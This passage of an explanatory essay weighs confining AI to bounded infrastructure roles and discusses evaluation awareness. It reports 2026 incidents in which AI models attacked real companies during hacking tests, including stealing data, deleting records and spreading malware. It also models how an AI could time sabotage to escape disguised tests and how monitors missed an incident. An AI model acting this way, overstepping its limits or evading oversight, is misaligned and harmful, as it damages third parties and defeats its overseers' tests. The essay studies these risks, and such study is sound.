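Those results are about bodies of facts, but awareness that a job is real is more like a conclusion, which a model can reach from facts it needs for other purposes. For example, a model made to forget what it had read about flight simulators could still notice that the clouds repeat. An owner might also accidentally undo some of the unlearning by training the model on records from real sites.

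### Changing the model's signals, or the tests

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it works. Heidari and colleagues found the direction in that activity that separates tests from ordinary chats, then added a multiple of it at one layer as the model wrote. Steering four models towards "test" raised their stated awareness of being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering them towards "real user" didn't reliably reduce it, partly because it was already close to zero. Strong steering either way could damage the output, and one model sometimes returned nothing.

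Most researchers who use this method want a model to treat a test as real, whereas the commenter wants it to treat real work as practice. The commenter's direction is the one in which pushing had a clear effect. But a model that talks more about tests may still be able to tell them from real work, because it could have other internal signals that distinguish one job from another.

The side effects on behaviour are hard to predict. In earlier experiments summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), such pushes changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. Adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models little, if at all. In other experiments, described in *Xeno-Interpretability*, removing such reasoning could make models act covertly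 more often.

More realistic tests don't damage the model, because they change only what it sees. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Engineers could do the same with a finished bridge, giving the AI the project files up to some decision and letting it continue from there.

Li and colleagues found that in real transcripts, the style of the model that had written the original answers affected how test-like the conversation seemed. The effect remained after they removed and rewrote up to nine of the final messages. This style is a sign of which model wrote the answers, which isn't quite the same as a sign that the conversation is a test. But a model that finds another model's habits in what should be its own earlier work has a reason to be suspicious. A repair robot might likewise notice that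 the cuts it supposedly made an hour ago don't match the way it cuts.

### Does better reasoning bring it back?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argue that developers can't improve a model's reasoning without also making it more aware of its situation. Rules of logic work the same way on any subject, so a model that gets better at explaining a patient's symptoms also gets better at explaining why its own instructions look the way they do. It can notice patterns in its work, think of explanations for them and work out what each explanation would imply.

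In one of their examples, a model reasons that it is probably in a safety test because safety tests involve increasingly sensitive questions and so does its current conversation. Ordinary users can also ask increasingly sensitive questions, so this inference is a judgement about probability, although they present it as a deduction.

Suppose 60% of a model's practice engineering jobs come with complete paperwork, compared with 10% of its real ones. If half of all jobs are practice, a job with complete paperwork is 86% likely to be practice. If only one job in 100 is practice, the figure is 6%. Better reasoning helps the model do this calculation, but the model can't get the percentages from reasoning alone. People can still limit what it learns about how they design tests, and make practice paperwork as messy as real paperwork.

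Sahoo and colleagues also offer a proof, which assumes that the model already has some facts about itself and that general improvements in reasoning also improve its reasoning about those facts. Both assumptions are plausible for today's large models but less certain for a narrow system that sees only redrawn pictures of bolts. The proof is therefore good reason to expect disguises to get weaker as models improve, but it doesn't give a level of ability at which disguises must fail. Sahoo and colleagues add that punishing a model for saying it is being tested may only teach it to keep quiet.

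Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are more pessimistic. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a plan to train an AI in increasingly large simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. They expect a very capable AI to tell the difference easily. The real world is big enough to explain where the AI came from, with people and industries that could have built it. It contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, whereas most simulated worlds are much smaller than the AI. Its physical laws are also simple, unlike the arbitrary rules of a video game.

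They also describe a test the AI could carry out itself. It makes a brilliant trade on the stock market and watches the billion trades that people make in response over the next day. A simulator could easily invent a billion foolish trades, but it would have great trouble inventing the ones real people would make in response to a superhuman trade.

This is convincing for an AI that can explore the world and act in it for days. It is much less convincing for a robot arm that unloads one part and then forgets, because the arm can't trade shares, measure the world's computing power or investigate its own origins. But such a robot doesn't need to be very capable, and the jobs that do need a very capable AI would give it much more to examine. An AI designing an estuary crossing would spend months exchanging questions and answers with surveyors, suppliers and local objectors. People would have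 to invent believable answers from all of them for every practice bridge.

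## Would an AI that cannot tell be safer?

If an AI could not tell a real repair from a practice one, tests would be much more trustworthy. But an AI that mistook real work for practice might do things to real people and machines that it would otherwise do only in an exercise. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and some of them said or assumed that their targets were part of the exercise.

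### Why test results would carry over

An AI can't limit its misbehavior to real work unless it can tell which work is real. If real and practice jobs look identical to it, it has to treat them alike. A robot that leaves a bolt loose in one practice job in 1,000 will then do the same in about one real job in 1,000.

An imperfect disguise gives weaker protection. In the earlier camera example, one feature of the picture is δ = 0.02 standard deviations higher in real frames than in simulated ones. A dishonest robot could wait for unusually strong signs that a job is real, so that it misbehaves in only one practice job in 1,000. After n independent frames, the share of real jobs in which it could misbehave is at most

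Φ(δ × √n − 3.09)

where 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds one time in 1,000.

| Time at 30 frames a second | Real jobs in which it could misbehave |
|---|---|
| Any length, with a perfect disguise | 1 in 1,000 |
| 13 seconds | 4 in 1,000 |
| 1 minute | 12 in 1,000 |
| Just under 6 minutes | 138 in 1,000 |
| 15 minutes | 578 in 1,000 |
| 1 hour | Nearly all |

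Uncertainty could also deter an AI that is willing to gamble. If p is the chance that a job is real, G is what the AI gains by sabotaging a real job, and L is what it loses when inspectors catch it in a practice one, sabotage pays only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

With 1,000 practice jobs for every real one, an AI that could not tell them apart would expect to benefit from sabotage only if the gain from sabotaging a real job were over 1,000 times the loss from being caught in a practice one. This assumes that inspectors catch every sabotaged practice job. Even then, an AI that hoped to take over a power grid might still take the risk.

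Disguising tests makes an AI's bad behaviour show up in them, but doesn't make the AI behave well. Exposing bad behaviour helps only if the inspectors recognise it and the owner then refuses to use the AI. The case for disguising tests therefore depends on having an AI that passes them.

The tests also have to resemble the work. Making them more realistic increases that resemblance while making it harder for the AI to tell them from real jobs. Filtering, unlearning or steering can make the AI worse at noticing the differences, but doesn't remove them. Suppose 1% of real jobs involve something that no test contains, such as a bird's nest in a switch cabinet, and the AI gets half of those jobs wrong. A failure rate of one in 1,000 in the tests would become about six in 1,000 in real work, even if the AI were honest.

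### Real targets in supposedly simulated tests

The incidents at all three companies happened in tests involving Irregular, a firm that assesses AI models' hacking abilities. The tests were mainly capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from another machine in a fictional scenario. Configuration mistakes had given the models internet access.

Anthropic has published the most about what its models did. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the secret. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

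Google confirmed in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one, and that Gemini stopped as soon as it realised it had reached real companies. In *Another 'rogue' AI incident?*, Jha reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed the sites were within the scope of the test. This is Google's description of what the model believed, and neither account includes the reasoning behind it.

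Much less is known about Meta's model. A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Willison (2026) remarked that readers had heard this explanation before. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. These accounts don't establish what the model had been told or whether it mistook the company for part of the test.

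| Model | What it did | What it took the target for | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked one real company in four runs, copied user data and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's database | Part of a simulation, according to its written reasoning | No |
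| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Part of a copy of the internet, and later a real system | Yes, after realising it was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth | Not yet studied in depth |
| Gemini | Got into three companies' systems | Sites within the scope of the test, according to Google | Yes, in all three cases |
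| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into a company and reportedly changed its systems | Not established | Not established |

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a later assessment, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* still gives the simpler explanation that models "believed they were in simulated environments".

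Mythos 5 is the hardest case to interpret. Early in its run, it reasoned that if the internet were real, publishing the software would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier work, the copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Studies of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. The published evidence doesn't settle what Mythos 5 believed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

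Such behaviour is also rare enough for ordinary testing to miss. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Inspectors could run 2,995 simulations, enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, and still have at least a 74% chance of seeing no such incident.

### Did it matter what the models believed?

Anthropic tested this by rerunning its models from chosen points in the incidents, after changing the evidence they saw. It found that clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

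The internal research model stopped by itself in the original run but continued attacking in most of the reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, but it had no reason to doubt that it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

Making a model less inclined to see its work as a test can therefore have almost no effect or stop it completely, depending on the model and on how strong the evidence is. The earlier steering experiments gave similarly mixed results. Models do not consistently behave worse, or better, when they stop suspecting a test.

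Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after saying that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems. But if these models would hold back from attacking a system they knew was real, hiding whether a system was real would remove that restraint.

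Doubts about tests also lead evaluators to rely on experience with models in real use. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. It also recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. At the time, Anthropic had not yet discovered that an early version of the model had broken into other organisations' systems in January. That happened in a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about public use. But how much reassurance weeks without a known incident can provide depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents.

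### A robot on a power line

Capture-the-flag exercises are a special case, because the model's task is to attack something. Practice at repairing a power line would normally teach a robot to be careful, so a robot that mistook a real repair for practice might do no harm, depending on how it treats simulated people.

Say a storm has damaged a power line in the countryside. The robot has to isolate the damaged stretch by opening a switch at each end, mend it and restore the power. It doesn't know whether a crew is working there too. Restoring the power too soon could kill someone. So could failing to isolate the line completely, for instance if a farm's solar panels are still feeding it.

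The robot can ask the control room whether a crew is on the line, since that is part of the task context. The disguise should hide only whether the job, including any crew, is real.

The disguise would help if the robot had learned to make that call only when it thought inspectors were scoring it. If it couldn't tell practice jobs from real ones, it would risk a recorded failure every time it skipped the call. A few thousand realistic practice jobs without a missed call would then be good evidence that it rarely skips the call on real jobs.

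A robot convinced that it is practising might treat a warning from its crew leader as part of a script. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake, at least according to its written reasoning, when it took the real systems installing its software for scripted actors.

Suppose the call delays the repair by ten minutes, at a cost of £100, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone is still on the power line. If the robot counts a death as a loss of £10 million, skipping the call has an expected cost of £10,000, so it should call. Now suppose it thinks only one job in 1,000 is real and gives no weight to simulated deaths. The expected cost of skipping the call falls to £10, which is less than the £100 cost of the delay, so it should restore the power without calling.

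This happens only if the robot still cares about delays in a simulation. If it ignored simulated delays as well as simulated deaths, both would count for less by the same proportion, and it would still make the call. The danger comes from an exercise in which finishing the job counts but hurting people doesn't. Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned a little like this. Anthropic found several points where the model came across evidence that the internet was real and remarked that its plan would succeed either way.

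A large number of practice jobs therefore makes sabotage a bad gamble, but it also makes calling the control room seem like a waste of time to a robot that discounts simulated harm.

The people and systems supervising the robot should be able to tell which jobs are real, even if the robot can't. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A power company could instead require its control room to check the company's own record of where the crews are and give approval before any switch closes.

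### Treating every task as real

People could also train the robot to give a simulated crew as much weight as a real one, and instruct it to act as if every job were real. Its caution then wouldn't depend on guessing correctly whether a job is real. Electricians already follow a similar rule when they treat a wire as live until a test shows it is dead.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no internet access. If somebody has misconfigured the test, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. The power company could likewise tell its robot not to restore power until the crew leader confirms that everyone is clear, which is much safer than telling it that nobody is on the line.

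The robot has to confirm that it has permission, not just treat the task as real, because Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real. Even clear limits don't guarantee obedience. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models it tested to act against systems outside an exercise's scope.

This policy would work alongside a disguise, which is meant to catch an AI that only pretends to be careful during tests. The policy protects people from a careful AI that mistakes real work for practice. It can't replace the disguise or other checks on the AI's work, because a deceptive AI could agree to treat every task as real and then ignore the policy whenever it recognised a real job.

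Treating work as real takes more time when a job could do more harm. If the company restores power to 2,000 sections of line a year, a ten-minute call each time adds about 333 hours of outages and costs £200,000. Under the earlier assumption about crews, the calls could also prevent about two deaths a year. A robot that moves finished parts to a table would gain nothing from such calls. It can treat its work as real by checking that nobody's hand is in the way.

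Refused tests could be a bigger problem. Capture-the-flag exercises involve actions that would be crimes outside the exercise, so a model that treated every target as real would refuse many of these tests. Developers would then learn less about how dangerous the model could be if misused. They could test a version without the refusals, as Anthropic sometimes does with versions trained only to be helpful, but that version's behaviour would be weaker evidence about the model the public uses.

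Infrastructure owners would have less trouble with this, because few repair tests need the AI itself to do something that would be wrong in real life. For example, an owner might want to know whether a safety cut-off would stop a robot from restoring power to an occupied line. A robot following the policy should refuse to try, but an ordinary program can send the same command to the cut-off on a test rig.

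### Deciding what an AI should know

Some researchers think developers should choose how aware an artificial system is based on its task. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, without implying that the system is conscious. It proposes separate measures for awareness of space, time, the system's own body, its own thinking, and the actions open to it.

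For the robot on the power line, these would include knowing where the crew was last seen and how long ago, whether its own voltage sensor works, how sure it is that the line is dead, and which switches it can operate. None of them requires it to know whether the job is a test. The list is mostly task context, which is a reason to give the robot plenty of that context and leave out facts it doesn't need.

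More information doesn't always help. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment with a swarm of robots moving boxes. The researchers varied whether the robots knew a box's exact location or only which quarter of the area it was in, and whether they could diagnose a fault or only detect one. The robots were not most efficient when they had the most information about both. This is evidence about efficiency, though, and a robot near a power line may need information even if it slows the robot down.

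A system needs to know whether its work is real only to the extent that its good behaviour depends on knowing. A repair robot that protects simulated and real crews equally doesn't need to know, but a model trained to attack simulated companies does, because clear evidence that it has reached a real company may be the only thing that makes it stop.

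## What would confinement cost, and would it last?

The LessWrong commenter thinks society would lose little by keeping AI out of bridge design, because design fees are only about 10% of the cost of a new bridge. That figure is about right, or a little low. But the design also determines how much people pay for everything else, so the fee is a poor measure of what a better design is worth.

### What people pay for design

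American highway departments track "preliminary engineering", which is all the planning, environmental work and design they do before inviting builders to bid. Hollar, Arocho and colleagues, in *Development of a Regression Model to Predict Preliminary Engineering Costs*, cite a 2002 survey of 25 state departments that put it at 10.3% of construction cost on average, with answers from 4% to 20%. That average is just over 9% of the two costs combined, very close to the commenter's figure.

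Records of actual bridges mostly show a larger share. In *Preliminary Engineering Cost Trends for Highway Projects*, Liu, Hummer and colleagues (2011) found an average of 27.8% of construction cost on 461 bridge projects in North Carolina, compared with 11.7% on 188 road projects. In Missouri, the average for bridge replacements was 10.0% in 2011–14, according to *Three Year Average Engineering Factors*, a table from the state's transport department (MoDOT). The average was 16.2% in the 2019 edition and 17.7% in the 2025 edition, the most recent, but the 2025 figure covers only eleven projects in one district.

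The commenter was talking only about design fees, and preliminary engineering includes much other work. The North Carolina average also gives small bridges the same weight as large ones, so the share of total spending could be lower. So 10% is a reasonable guess for designing the bridge, but probably too low for all the work before construction.

Repairs need less preliminary work. In the same Missouri district, that work averaged 5.1% of construction cost on 25 bridge rehabilitations. If people keep designing repairs, they give up very little of what AI could save on those jobs.

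### How many bridges need work

The commenter said that 7% of American bridges need replacing and about 40% need work. More recently, the American Road & Transportation Builders Association (ARTBA, 2025) counted 220,295 bridges, or 35% of the total, that need major repair or replacement, at an estimated cost of $467 billion. It says 74,472 of them, about 12% of all bridges, should be replaced. The commenter's 7% instead matches the share of bridges in poor condition.

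The association represents the companies that would do the work, so it has an interest in a long list. The Congressional Research Service's *Highway Bridges* (2026) counts about 42,000 bridges in poor condition and explains that a poor bridge isn't necessarily unsafe. Officials close bridges they decide are unsafe. About 3,600 bridges were closed in 2025, and another 62,000 had weight limits.

Even so, owners replace bridges slowly. According to ASCE's *2025 Infrastructure Report Card*, they replaced about 4,927 a year between 2014 and 2023. At that rate, a bridge built today would have to last 126 years, while the minimum design life for a new highway bridge is 75 years.

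### Cheaper building or better designs

Suppose a bridge costs 100 units, of which 10 pay for the design and 90 pay for making and building it. If AI and robots save a fraction *a* of the 90, and a better design needs a fraction *s* less material and labour, then

total = 10 + 90 × (1 − a) × (1 − s)

If robots halve the cost of making and building, the total falls from 100 to 55. Eliminating the design fee would save only 10 more. But a new design that needs 30% less material and labour would cut the total to 41.5, even with the full design fee.

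The commenter imagined robots doing anything from 10% to 95% of the labour. In the table, the whole 90 counts as labour, as it did for the commenter.

| Share of making and building cost that robots save | Existing design | Existing design, no fee | New design needing 30% less, full fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 81 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 55 | 45 | 41.5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 4.5 | 13.2 |

As long as construction is expensive, a design is valuable mainly for what it saves later. In the first row, the better design saves 24.3 units, more than twice its fee. Once robots cut the making cost by more than about 63%, removing the fee saves more than the better design does. In the last row, the fee is nearly 70% of the price. So if the commenter's plan worked extremely well, human designers would become the main expense, and bridge owners would have a strong reason to replace them.

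The result also depends on the fee. At North Carolina's average rate, preliminary engineering would be about 22 of the 100 units. If robots then halved the rest, free preliminary work would save 22 units and the better design only 12. But an AI designer couldn't save all 22, because some of that money pays for work such as environmental studies.

The commenter's plan looks better if we consider how many bridges the country could replace. If the average bridge cost 55 instead of 100, the present budget would replace the whole stock in about 70 years, less than the 75-year design life. At 41.5, it would take a little over 52 years. Robots that halved the cost of building existing designs could therefore be enough to keep up, if money is the only constraint on replacement.

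The 30% saving is only an assumption, but people sometimes save that much without AI. The Short Span Steel Bridge Alliance's *ARTBA Report Finds 36 Percent of U.S. Bridges Require Major Repair* says that Whitman County in Washington State saved 32% on a bridge replacement by using steel. The alliance promotes steel bridges, and this is a single project, but a county engineer can compare steel with concrete without a superintelligence. Confinement would therefore cost only the part of the saving that people and ordinary software would miss.

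The same is true of power grids. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the choice of equipment greatly affected the cost, but a conventional optimiser found the cheaper packages.

### Building the same design again

Reusing designs also saves money. If ten bridges share one design, the design fee for each falls from 10 units to 1, plus the cost of adapting the design to each site. The builders should also get better at building it.

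Nuclear reactors are a good test of this because countries have built them in series. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, found that experience with similar reactors in France and the United States made later ones cheaper, but only when the same architect-engineer firm was responsible. They also found that having fewer kinds of reactor under construction at once lowered costs by shortening construction times, while innovation raised costs. These findings support the commenter's preference for designs that people already have.

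But repetition doesn't guarantee savings. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that later American plants of a given type cost more than the first. Over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. At recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

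Robots could improve productivity without changing the reactor. But the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues call for a new approach to engineering design, and their findings suggest that copying a hard-to-build design will stay expensive.

The commenter's short sessions would make it harder to learn from repetition, because the AI keeps no memory and people would have to carry the lessons from one reactor to the next.

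### The case for letting AI design

Autodesk sells design software, so it has an obvious interest in more AI design. Its chief executive argues in *Autodesk CEO* (Anagnost, 2024) that America doesn't have enough labour, resources or materials to prepare its infrastructure for the future. He says that almost 250,000 bridges will need replacing in the next two decades. If he is right about the shortages, the country needs designs that use less of all three than current ones do.

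Anagnost also says AI can cut design time for major projects from months to minutes without reducing quality, but he offers no measurements to support this. His main example is a housing development in California that cut time, cost and carbon by almost half compared with traditional local housing. He credits AI with reducing construction waste, but one of Autodesk's partners was a company that builds homes in a factory, so the design software may have contributed little.

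Producing designs faster might not get a bridge built much sooner, either. Liu and colleagues found that preliminary engineering took an average of 66 months on 416 of the North Carolina bridges. They don't report how much of that time engineers spent on design, and a faster AI designer can't shorten a wait for a budget or a planning decision.

Anagnost suggests that AI could help prevent another collapse like that of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which a container ship struck in 2024. The Congressional Research Service reports that federal investigators found the bridge's risk of such a collapse above the accepted threshold. They also identified 68 other bridges whose owners hadn't assessed this risk using recent ship traffic. By late November 2025, owners had yet to finish 32 of those assessments. Even a confined AI system could help with this work, because it involves applying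 a known method to existing bridges.

Carol Haddock, the incoming president of the American Society of Civil Engineers, said closing the country's infrastructure investment gap would take $3.7 trillion over ten years, according to WPSU's *Aging water, transportation systems pull Pennsylvania’s infrastructure grade down to a ‘C-’* (2026). In Pennsylvania, excavators still dig up century-old water pipes made from hollow logs. The society's members would design many of the replacements, so they have an interest in this spending too.

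But much of this work needs money more than new ideas. Shirley Clark, one of the society's technical directors, told WPSU that low dams on the Susquehanna become "drowning machines" in some floods. She said engineers already know how to fix them, but it takes investment. A federal analysis suggests that bridge spending at recent levels could clear about 90% of the investment backlog over 20 years.

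A standard design would also suit most of the bridges in poor condition. Over four-fifths of them are in rural areas, and these tend to be small and lightly used. Urban bridges are a harder case because they are generally much larger and account for 58% of the total deck area in poor condition. Even there, an owner might have less need for a new kind of bridge than for a clever way to replace the old one without closing the road.

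Open-ended design is worth much more when people have no adequate design to copy. Nobody has a working fusion power plant, for instance, so robots can't rebuild one. The US Energy Department hopes for AI-designed reactors partly because of this kind of gain. If a new type of plant would save a country £1 billion a year, and confinement delayed it by ten years, the delay would cost £10 billion, however small the design fee. This estimate assumes that AI could produce a safe design ten years sooner, which nobody has shown so far.

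*Toward deep automation*, from Drexler's newsletter, makes a related argument about factories. It describes a product that takes 1,000 movements to make. A factory could use general-purpose robots or a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one movement. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. But designing all those devices is often the expensive part. AI that designs machines would therefore matter more than AI that controls robots, and a rule limiting AI to fabrication would give up most of the benefit.

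These numbers are illustrative and apply to factories that repeat the same movements millions of times. The newsletter accepts that human-like robots may be useful in places built for people, where work needs improvisation. Repairing an old bridge is that sort of work. Owners can also run a factory machine, measure its output and scrap it before anyone depends on it. They could therefore let AI design the machine that makes the bolts, but not the bridge, and keep a good part of the gain.

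### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if the drawbacks of confinement are acceptable, people might abandon it. Tool AIs leave every action to people, but Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push developers to turn them into agents.

His first reason is economic. Waiting for a person to approve each step takes time and money, so a company that lets the AI act will often beat one that doesn't. His second reason is that an agent can choose actions that improve its own thinking, such as which data to collect, which calculation to run next, and when to stop. It should therefore become better than a tool even at answering questions.

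The second reason applies well to engineering. A tool asked about a foundation has to work from the borehole records it receives, while an agent can request a third borehole between two whose records conflict. The agent that redesigned the stent also chose which designs to simulate, which probably helped it improve the stent with only fifteen simulations.

But someone could let an AI run any calculation it likes inside a closed computer and still forbid it to contact a supplier or change the bridge's concept. That would keep much of the benefit Branwen describes. His economic argument is also weaker for bridges than for trading shares, because a week of human review adds little time to a project that takes years to plan. It would be much stronger if robots could build a bridge in a week.

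Hobson doubted that people could agree to keep AI in bounded roles for long. He pointed out that there would be plenty of chips, huge rewards for making AI more powerful, and no agreement about where serious danger begins. He described keeping AI bounded as a balancing act for an entire civilisation and didn't think ours was competent enough to manage it.

Uncertainty about the threshold makes this especially hard. If everyone knew that a certain level of AI was dangerous, a country would lose little by stopping just below it. When nobody knows, each country can tell itself that one more step is probably safe. The same could happen on a smaller scale with bridges. An owner who has let AI adapt 500 standard overbridges without trouble may see little harm in letting it choose the next type of bridge.

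### Do robots have to come first?

The commenter's answer was that the dangerous stage may take a long time to arrive. In the commenter's model, an AI's ability grows only with the logarithm of its computing power, so ten times as many chips would add fairly little. Making far more chips requires mines, power stations, factories and the robots to run them. The number of robots would grow roughly as

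R(t) = R₀ × e^(t/τ)

where R₀ is the number at the start and τ is a time constant in years. The commenter had worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, on a rough guess of two to three years for τ. The number of robots would then double every 1.4 to 2.1 years, and a thousandfold increase would take between 14 and 21 years. People could spend that time using AI in bounded roles.

Hobson thought the logarithm came from the crude method of asking the same model for more answers and keeping a good one. A better algorithm might get much more from the same chips. He also doubted that robots could multiply so easily. Engineers have to work out how to automate each step of each process, down to putting rubber gloves on their moulds, and broken robots would pile up waiting for human repairers. If he is right on both counts, dangerous AI will arrive sooner and robots later, leaving even less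 time for the commenter's plan.

Another writer on LessWrong examined which jobs an economy would have to automate if it existed mainly to build more robots and factories. The analysis breaks American occupations into tasks and weights each task by the number of people who do it. It assumes that AI can already do almost any job a remote worker can.

On this estimate, more than half of the tasks either disappear or need only a remote worker. Another 33% need movement and skilled hands. About half of that manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors and 18% is maintenance and repair. The writer considers maintenance and repair particularly hard to automate, because breakdowns vary widely and often happen in cramped places. The writer didn't assess the construction tasks one by one, so the estimate is more useful for showing where the difficulties are than for predicting dates.

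If the assumption is right, AI would be able to do the design, planning and paperwork years before there were enough robots to do the construction. In the meantime, people could do the manual work under AI direction. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect AI to direct human workers before robots can replace them. This arrangement would be the reverse of the commenter's policy, in which people decide what to build and machines do the labour. A shortage of robots would slow construction but wouldn't prevent people from using AI for design.

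### What developers did in 2026

Software shows how quickly a company can hand people's work over to AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't measure who decided what to build. Programmers can also test most code in minutes and undo a bad change, so they have less reason to be careful than a bridge owner does. Still, the change took little more than a year at a company that often warns about AI's dangers.

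Recent pauses at OpenAI also suggest that developers can hold back. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, another agent got past restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would then pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

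These decisions must have been expensive, so they count against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. But OpenAI made them after something had gone wrong. Confinement would require people to give up open-ended design before any AI-designed bridge has collapsed, and to do so for decades. The companies also set the terms of their own restraint and can change them. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. This is the kind of competitive pressure Hobson had in mind.

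A limit on infrastructure design might last longer than a limit on AI development. Anagnost complains that public owners of infrastructure are slow to adopt digital technology, but that slowness would be useful here. State and local governments own about 98% of American highway bridges, and a department that already has to approve each design could refuse one from an AI. The limit would be harder to maintain for private data centres, because an AI company short of computing power would gain a lot from a faster design and would have its own AI to produce one.

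### What the law covers

The critical infrastructure category in the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers operation rather than design. An AI system counts as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Examples in the Act's introductory text include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

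An AI that monitors the pressure in a water main fits this description. An AI that designs a bridge has a much broader job but doesn't fit, because it plays no part in running the finished bridge. The Act therefore regulates some bounded roles and leaves open-ended design to other laws, which is almost the opposite of where the commenter draws the line. It exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, if they pose no significant risk.

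Even the operating rules don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for categories such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

American and British guidance has a similar emphasis. The US Department of Homeland Security's voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure, published in November 2024, warns about failures in the design of AI systems, not in the design of dams or substations. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that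 controls physical processes, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies want people to stay responsible for safety and advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

An operator who followed this guidance would not let a language model decide when to open a circuit breaker. The operator could still ask the model to design the whole substation without departing from the guidance or coming under the Act's infrastructure category. The main legal check on that design would be the ordinary requirement that an engineer approve it and be accountable for it.
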